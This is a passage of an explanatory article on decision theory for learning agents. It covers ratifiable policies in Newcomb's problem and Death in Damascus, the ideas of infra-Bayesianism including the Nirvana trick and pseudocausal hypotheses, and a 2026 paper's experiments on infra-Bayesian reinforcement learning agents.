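- the policy as a whole: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

The best policy is to always take one box, which brings 10. But whatever p is, the learner finds that taking both boxes brings 5 more, so it takes both more often. This lowers p, which reduces the rewards from both actions. If the learner converges and never stops exploring, it ends up always taking both boxes and getting 5.

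The result depends on what the predictor forecasts. If it forecasts each action with a fixed accuracy, and can foresee any randomising by the agent, the box is usually full when the agent takes one box and empty when it takes both, so the learner finds that one-boxing pays more. Bell and colleagues think a predictor that forecasts policies rather than individual actions is more realistic for AI systems, because a program can choose pseudo-randomly while anyone who has read its source code knows the probabilities it uses.

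They prove that if such a learner's estimates become accurate and it comes to take only the actions with the highest estimates, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable if, given that the agent follows it, no other action would be better than the ones it takes. Under any other policy, the learner would eventually estimate that a different action was better and switch to it. Always taking both boxes is ratifiable, because the opaque box is then empty and taking it alone would bring nothing. Always taking one box is not ratifiable, because the opaque box is then full and taking both would bring 15.

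A learner that stops exploring can avoid this limit, since it may never find out that taking both boxes would bring 15. It then only has to meet a weaker condition, that all the actions it still takes are equally good. Any policy that never randomises, such as always taking one box, meets this condition.

Ratifiable policies can also be poor. Suppose an agent plays a game with an opponent that follows the same policy. Each gets 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing otherwise. Always choosing *b* is ratifiable, because an agent that switches to *a* while its opponent chooses *b* gets nothing. But both would get twice as much if they always chose *a*.

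### Death in Damascus

Bell and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that at least one ratifiable policy exists if the environment's responses change continuously with the policy. A learner may still be unable to reach such a policy. In their example, a man tries to avoid Death by going to Damascus or Aleppo. He gets 0 if he meets Death and 10 if he doesn't. Death knows his policy but can't foresee the result of his randomising, so it goes to each city with the same probability as he does.

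| Probability that he goes to Damascus | Average reward in Damascus | Average reward in Aleppo | Average reward of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 9 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Tossing a fair coin is the best policy and the only ratifiable one. But many learners always take the action with the highest estimate, apart from occasional random exploration, so they never choose with even odds. When Damascus has the higher estimate, such a learner goes there almost every time and meets Death. Its estimate for Damascus then falls until Aleppo's is higher, and the same thing happens in Aleppo. If the learner explores 1% of the time, its average payoff is about 0.2, compared with 5 for tossing a coin.

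"Softmax" learners, whose probabilities change gradually as their estimates change, can do better. In one variant, the agent gets 5 instead of 0 when it meets Death in Aleppo, and the best policy is to go there two times in three. In simulations, softmax learners reliably found this policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three actions in which these learners drift away from the only ratifiable policy and almost surely never settle on any other. They suspect the same happens in a version of rock-paper-scissors where the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning, though they haven't proved it.

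These failures arise because the learner assigns values to actions. If it instead estimated the reward of each whole policy, it would learn that always taking one box brings 10 and always taking both brings 5. Bell and colleagues note that this avoids the problem in principle, but that nobody yet knows how practical it is. An agent usually has too many policies to try them all, so it needs beliefs about the rewards of the untried ones.

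### Hypotheses that leave most of the world out

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of belief and choice for agents whose world is too complex for any of their hypotheses to describe fully. Vanessa Kosoy originated most of its ideas and developed them with Alex Appel, who writes as Diffractor. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, they propose that an agent that can't learn the true environment may still learn some of its properties.

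*Infra-Bayesianism Distillation*, an informal guide to the theory, gives an example of how an ordinary Bayesian agent can go wrong. A world consists of two bits, and the agent gives some probability to 00, 01 and 10 but none to 11. If the true world is 11, the agent sees that the first bit is 1 and becomes certain, wrongly, that the second is 0. This happens because its prior has no "grain of truth", meaning that it gives the true world no probability.

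The guide also claims that no agent can have a complete model of a world that contains it, because the model would have to contain itself, and so on forever. A commenter correctly replied that a program can contain a compressed description of itself, but this doesn't help an agent whose predictor is much larger than the agent and has no short description.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. For example, the hypothesis that the first bit is 1 is the set of all distributions in which the first bit is certainly 1, whatever probabilities they assign to the second bit. The agent doesn't assign weights to these distributions, so its uncertainty among them is Knightian. Believing that the second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 would be a definite claim about that bit, which this hypothesis doesn't make. Similarly, the hypothesis that the prediction is right at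 least 90% of the time covers every predictor with at least that accuracy, however it works.

The agent chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward, across all the distributions in the set, is highest. Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's original boxes believes only that the predictor's accuracy is between 0.6 and 0.9. The lowest expected reward is $600,000 for one-boxing, at an accuracy of 0.6, and $101,000 for two-boxing, at an accuracy of 0.9. The agent therefore takes one box, even though it has no idea how the predictor works. In general, it takes one box if the lowest and highest accuracies it considers possible add up to more than 1.001. If it considers every accuracy from 0 to 1 possible, it takes both boxes, because two-boxing guarantees $1,000 and one-boxing guarantees nothing.

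In the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (AXRP, 2022), Kosoy says that taking any average over the set instead would turn the agent back into an ordinary Bayesian, which has guarantees only for worlds that match something in its prior. Planning for the worst case gives the agent a guarantee for every world with the property in question. According to *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, a later post in the same series, an agent that learns a class of hypotheses eventually does at least as well as it could have guaranteed if it had known from the start which of them were true. This holds only if the class is learnable, which rules out worlds where one early mistake does permanent damage.

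A commenter on the guide worried that an agent whose set contained every possible environment would act as if it lived in the worst one. The theory limits this danger by letting the agent give ordinary probabilities to several sets. Suppose it gives 1% probability to "the predictor is at least 90% accurate" and 99% to "the predictor may have any accuracy". One-boxing is then worth 1% of $900,000, or $9,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 under both hypotheses, so the agent takes one box.

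### Keeping the value of what didn't happen

A worst-case rule can make an agent abandon a good plan as soon as it learns something. In an example from Diffractor and Vanessa, the agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". It doesn't know which of two worlds it is in and assigns no probabilities to them.

| | Coin shows heads, says "heads" | Coin shows heads, says "tails" | Coin shows tails, says "heads" | Coin shows tails, says "tails" |
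|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy world | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reverse-heads world | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Before the toss, the best plan is to say "tails" whatever the coin shows. This plan averages 0.5 in the copy world and 0.75 in the other, so its worst case is 0.5. Naming the side the coin shows yields 1 in the copy world but only 0.25 in the other.

Now the coin lands heads. If the agent ignores what would have happened on tails, each answer brings 1 in one world and 0 in the other, so it has no reason to keep to its plan. The infra-Bayesian update instead keeps the expected reward from the branch that the observation ruled out. Since the agent would have said "tails" there, that branch contributes 0.5 in the copy world and 0.25 in the other. The heads branch also had a probability of one half, so its rewards count for half:

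- "heads": 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in the copy world, and 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 in the reverse-heads world
- "tails": 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 in the copy world, and 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 in the reverse-heads world

The worst case is again better for "tails", as it was before the toss.

Formally, each member of the set is a pair (m, b), where m is a probability distribution that may add up to less than 1 and b is a fixed amount of reward. The value of a policy under this pair is the expected reward under m, plus b. After an observation, the agent removes from m the histories that the observation rules out, adds their expected reward to b, and rescales the whole set. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* proves that an agent that updates this way never disagrees with its earlier self about which policy is better, which Taylor's rule doesn't guarantee. But to update this way, the agent must know what it would have done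 on the branches that didn't happen, and according to the post, real agents don't know this.

### One environment for each prediction

Diffractor and Vanessa use the "Nirvana trick" to state a hypothesis about a predictor without describing how the predictor responds to the agent's policy. For each policy the predictor might have forecast, they create one environment with that forecast built in. Each environment responds only to the agent's actions. If the agent ever acts differently from the built-in forecast, it receives an infinite reward, called Nirvana.

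| | Agent takes the opaque box only | Agent takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Environment with a forecast of one-boxing | $1,000,000 | infinite reward |
| Environment with a forecast of two-boxing | infinite reward | $1,000 |

The agent has Knightian uncertainty between the two environments, so it compares the worst entries in each column and takes one box. If the table contained the usual payoffs for wrong forecasts, $1,001,000 and $0, the worst case for one-boxing would be $0, so the agent would take both boxes.

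The agent never expects to receive the infinite reward. The reward only ensures that an environment with a wrong forecast is never the worst case. For each policy, the worst case is then the environment whose forecast matches that policy. This is as if a predictor had examined the policy and chosen the environment, but the agent needs no theory of how the predictor does this.

A commenter on the guide thought this was just evidential decision theory in disguise, with a probability of zero for every wrong prediction. The guide's author agreed that the two are equivalent in Newcomb's problem, but said they differ in counterfactual mugging. After the coin has landed tails, an evidential agent refuses to pay. An infra-Bayesian agent still counts the heads branch, which is worth half of $10,000 if the environment's built-in forecast is that the agent pays, and nothing otherwise. Paying costs half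 of $100, because tails also had a probability of one half. If the agent pays, the only environment without an infinite reward is the one with a forecast of payment, which is worth $5,000 − $50 = $4,950. If it refuses, the worst case is $0, so it pays, as an updateless agent would.

The infinite reward causes a problem for agents that randomise. An agent that tosses a private coin has some chance of contradicting every definite forecast, so its expected reward would seem to be infinite in every environment. Diffractor and Vanessa therefore allow only deterministic policies. An agent can still use a coin, but the coin has to be part of the environment, where it may be biased or a predictor may be able to read it. They also consider replacing the infinite reward with the highest normal reward in every round after a misprediction. This simplifies the mathematics but covers fewer problems, because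 a finite reward may not outweigh a misprediction about an unlikely or distant situation.

### Predictors that the agent can't prove wrong

The device fails if a wrong forecast prevents the situation in which the agent would have contradicted it. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* shows this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see into both boxes. One box holds $1. The other holds $100 if the predictor expects that the agent would take only that box if it saw the $100 inside, and is empty otherwise.

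The best policy with a perfect predictor is to take only the $100 box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. If the agent follows this policy in the environment that forecasts "takes both boxes whatever it sees", it finds the $100 box empty, takes both boxes and gets $1. This matches the forecast, so the agent receives no infinite reward. The forecast is wrong about what the agent would do with a full box, but the agent never sees a full box. The worst case for this policy is therefore $1, the same as for always taking both boxes, so the agent has no reason to prefer this policy.

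A hypothesis that avoids this problem is called pseudocausal. The exact condition is that if a distribution over histories is possible under one policy, it is also possible under any other policy that acts the same way in every history to which the distribution gives positive probability. A perfect predictor that shows the agent both boxes violates this condition. "The box is empty and the agent takes both" is possible for an agent that always takes both, but not for one that would take only that box if it were full, even though both agents act the same way when it is empty.

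The condition excludes perfect predictors when the agent must give something up in a good situation for that situation to arise. Parfit's hitchhiker with a perfect predictor as the driver is another example, because if the driver wrongly expects the agent not to pay, the agent never reaches the town where it would have paid. The condition allows perfect predictors when the agent makes a bad situation worse to prevent it from arising, as in XOR blackmail. Newcomb's original problem, Death in Damascus and counterfactual mugging also meet the condition.

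This is close to Taylor's idea of falsifiability, but it requires that the policy the agent actually follows, not just some other policy, have some chance of exposing a wrong forecast. Counterfactual mugging meets this requirement because the same built-in forecast exists on both branches, and on tails the agent's action can contradict it. The forecast plays the same role as the written record in Taylor's version.

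Even a slightly unreliable predictor can satisfy the condition. If the predictor fills or empties the visible box by mistake 1% of the time, an agent it wrongly expects to take both boxes will sometimes see a full box and contradict the forecast. The best policy's worst case then rises to $99.01, compared with $2 for always taking both. For perfect predictors, the post either assigns such contradictions an infinitely small probability or specifies directly what may happen under each policy, instead of deriving hypotheses from sets of environments.

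With these additions, the theory chooses the same policy as updateless decision theory in any single policy-dependent environment where choices in the distant future have little effect on the present. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, this condition covers a predictor that fills the box only if the agent will take one box for the next 100 rounds, but excludes one that fills it only if the agent will take one box forever. According to the post, these results assume the agent already has the right hypothesis and don't show that it could learn that hypothesis.

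### An implementation

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, present the first working program of this kind, for simple problems in which every round starts from the same situation. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the clear box holds $1 and the opaque box $10 or nothing. The agent chooses a probability p of taking one box. A predictor with accuracy α reads p and forecasts one-boxing with probability

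q = p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)

If α is 1, q equals p. If α is 0.5, q is 0.5 whatever the agent does. The agent gets $10 whenever the predictor forecasts one-boxing, and another $1 whenever it takes both boxes, so its average reward is

10q + (1 − p) = 11 − 10α + p(20α − 11)

If α is above 0.55, the last term is positive and the agent should always take one box. If α is below 0.55, the agent should always take both. This matches the general formula when the prize is ten times the sure sum.

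| Predictor's accuracy | Always takes one box | Always takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $5.00 | $6.00 |
| 0.55 | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| 0.9 | $9.00 | $2.00 |
| 1 | $10.00 | $1.00 |

In the simulations, the agent chose the best policy at every accuracy. A value-based learner that keeps exploring could settle only on taking both boxes, because that brings $1 more for any given p. At an accuracy of 0.9, it would therefore end up with $2.

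Aryal and colleagues gave their agent all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and they state that it had nothing to learn. It had only one hypothesis, with no Knightian uncertainty, so its worst case was its expected reward. It didn't need the Nirvana trick either, because the program calculates the prediction directly from the policy. The agent took one box because it compared whole policies, and an ordinary agent that maximised expected reward over policies would have done the same with the same information. The test therefore shows the advantage of evaluating policies rather than actions, but not how an agent should deal with a predictor it can't model.

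Aryal and colleagues claim that their agent takes one box "for the correct reason", whereas an evidential agent does so without modelling the problem's causal structure. But their agent has a correct description of the predictor only because they supplied it. An evidential agent that conditioned on its own policy would use the same formula and get the same answer. A causal agent choosing a policy under these conditions would also take one box, because the program passes the policy to the simulated predictor before the forecast is made, so the policy affects what is in the box. XOR blackmail would be a better test, since an agent should refuse to pay under infra-Bayesian theory and should pay under evidential theory, but Aryal and colleagues don't report trying it. They report the best results in Death in Damascus and a coordination game, but an evidential agent choosing among policies would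 do equally well in both.

### What worst-case reasoning costs

In a separate test, Aryal and colleagues gave the agent real Knightian uncertainty. The agent repeatedly chose between two levers. The first gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the second gave the same reward with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the first lever also had some chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had no definite probability for being in a risky world, while an ordinary Bayesian agent started with one. The table shows each agent's median regret, the expected reward it lost compared with an agent that knew everything about its world.

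| Share of worlds that are risky | Bayesian agent's initial probability of a risky world | Regret of the infra-Bayesian agent | Regret of the Bayesian agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 9.6 | 609.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 39.6 | 0.4 |

Worst-case reasoning prevented a very large loss when the Bayesian agent's prior was badly wrong. When the prior was right and most worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, which was 99 times the Bayesian agent's. The levers differ by 0.4 per pull, so this regret equals the loss from pulling the worse lever 99 times in a safe world. But the infra-Bayesian agent had no catastrophes in this setting, while the Bayesian agent had a catastrophe rate of 1.5%.

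An agent facing Newcomb's boxes can lose out in a similar way. If its only hypothesis allows every accuracy from 0 to 1, it takes both boxes for a guaranteed $1,000, even if nearly every predictor it could meet is 99% accurate and would have left it $1 million for taking only one. To do better, it has to exclude some accuracies or give some probability to a narrower hypothesis, and the worst-case rule doesn't determine which accuracies or how much probability.
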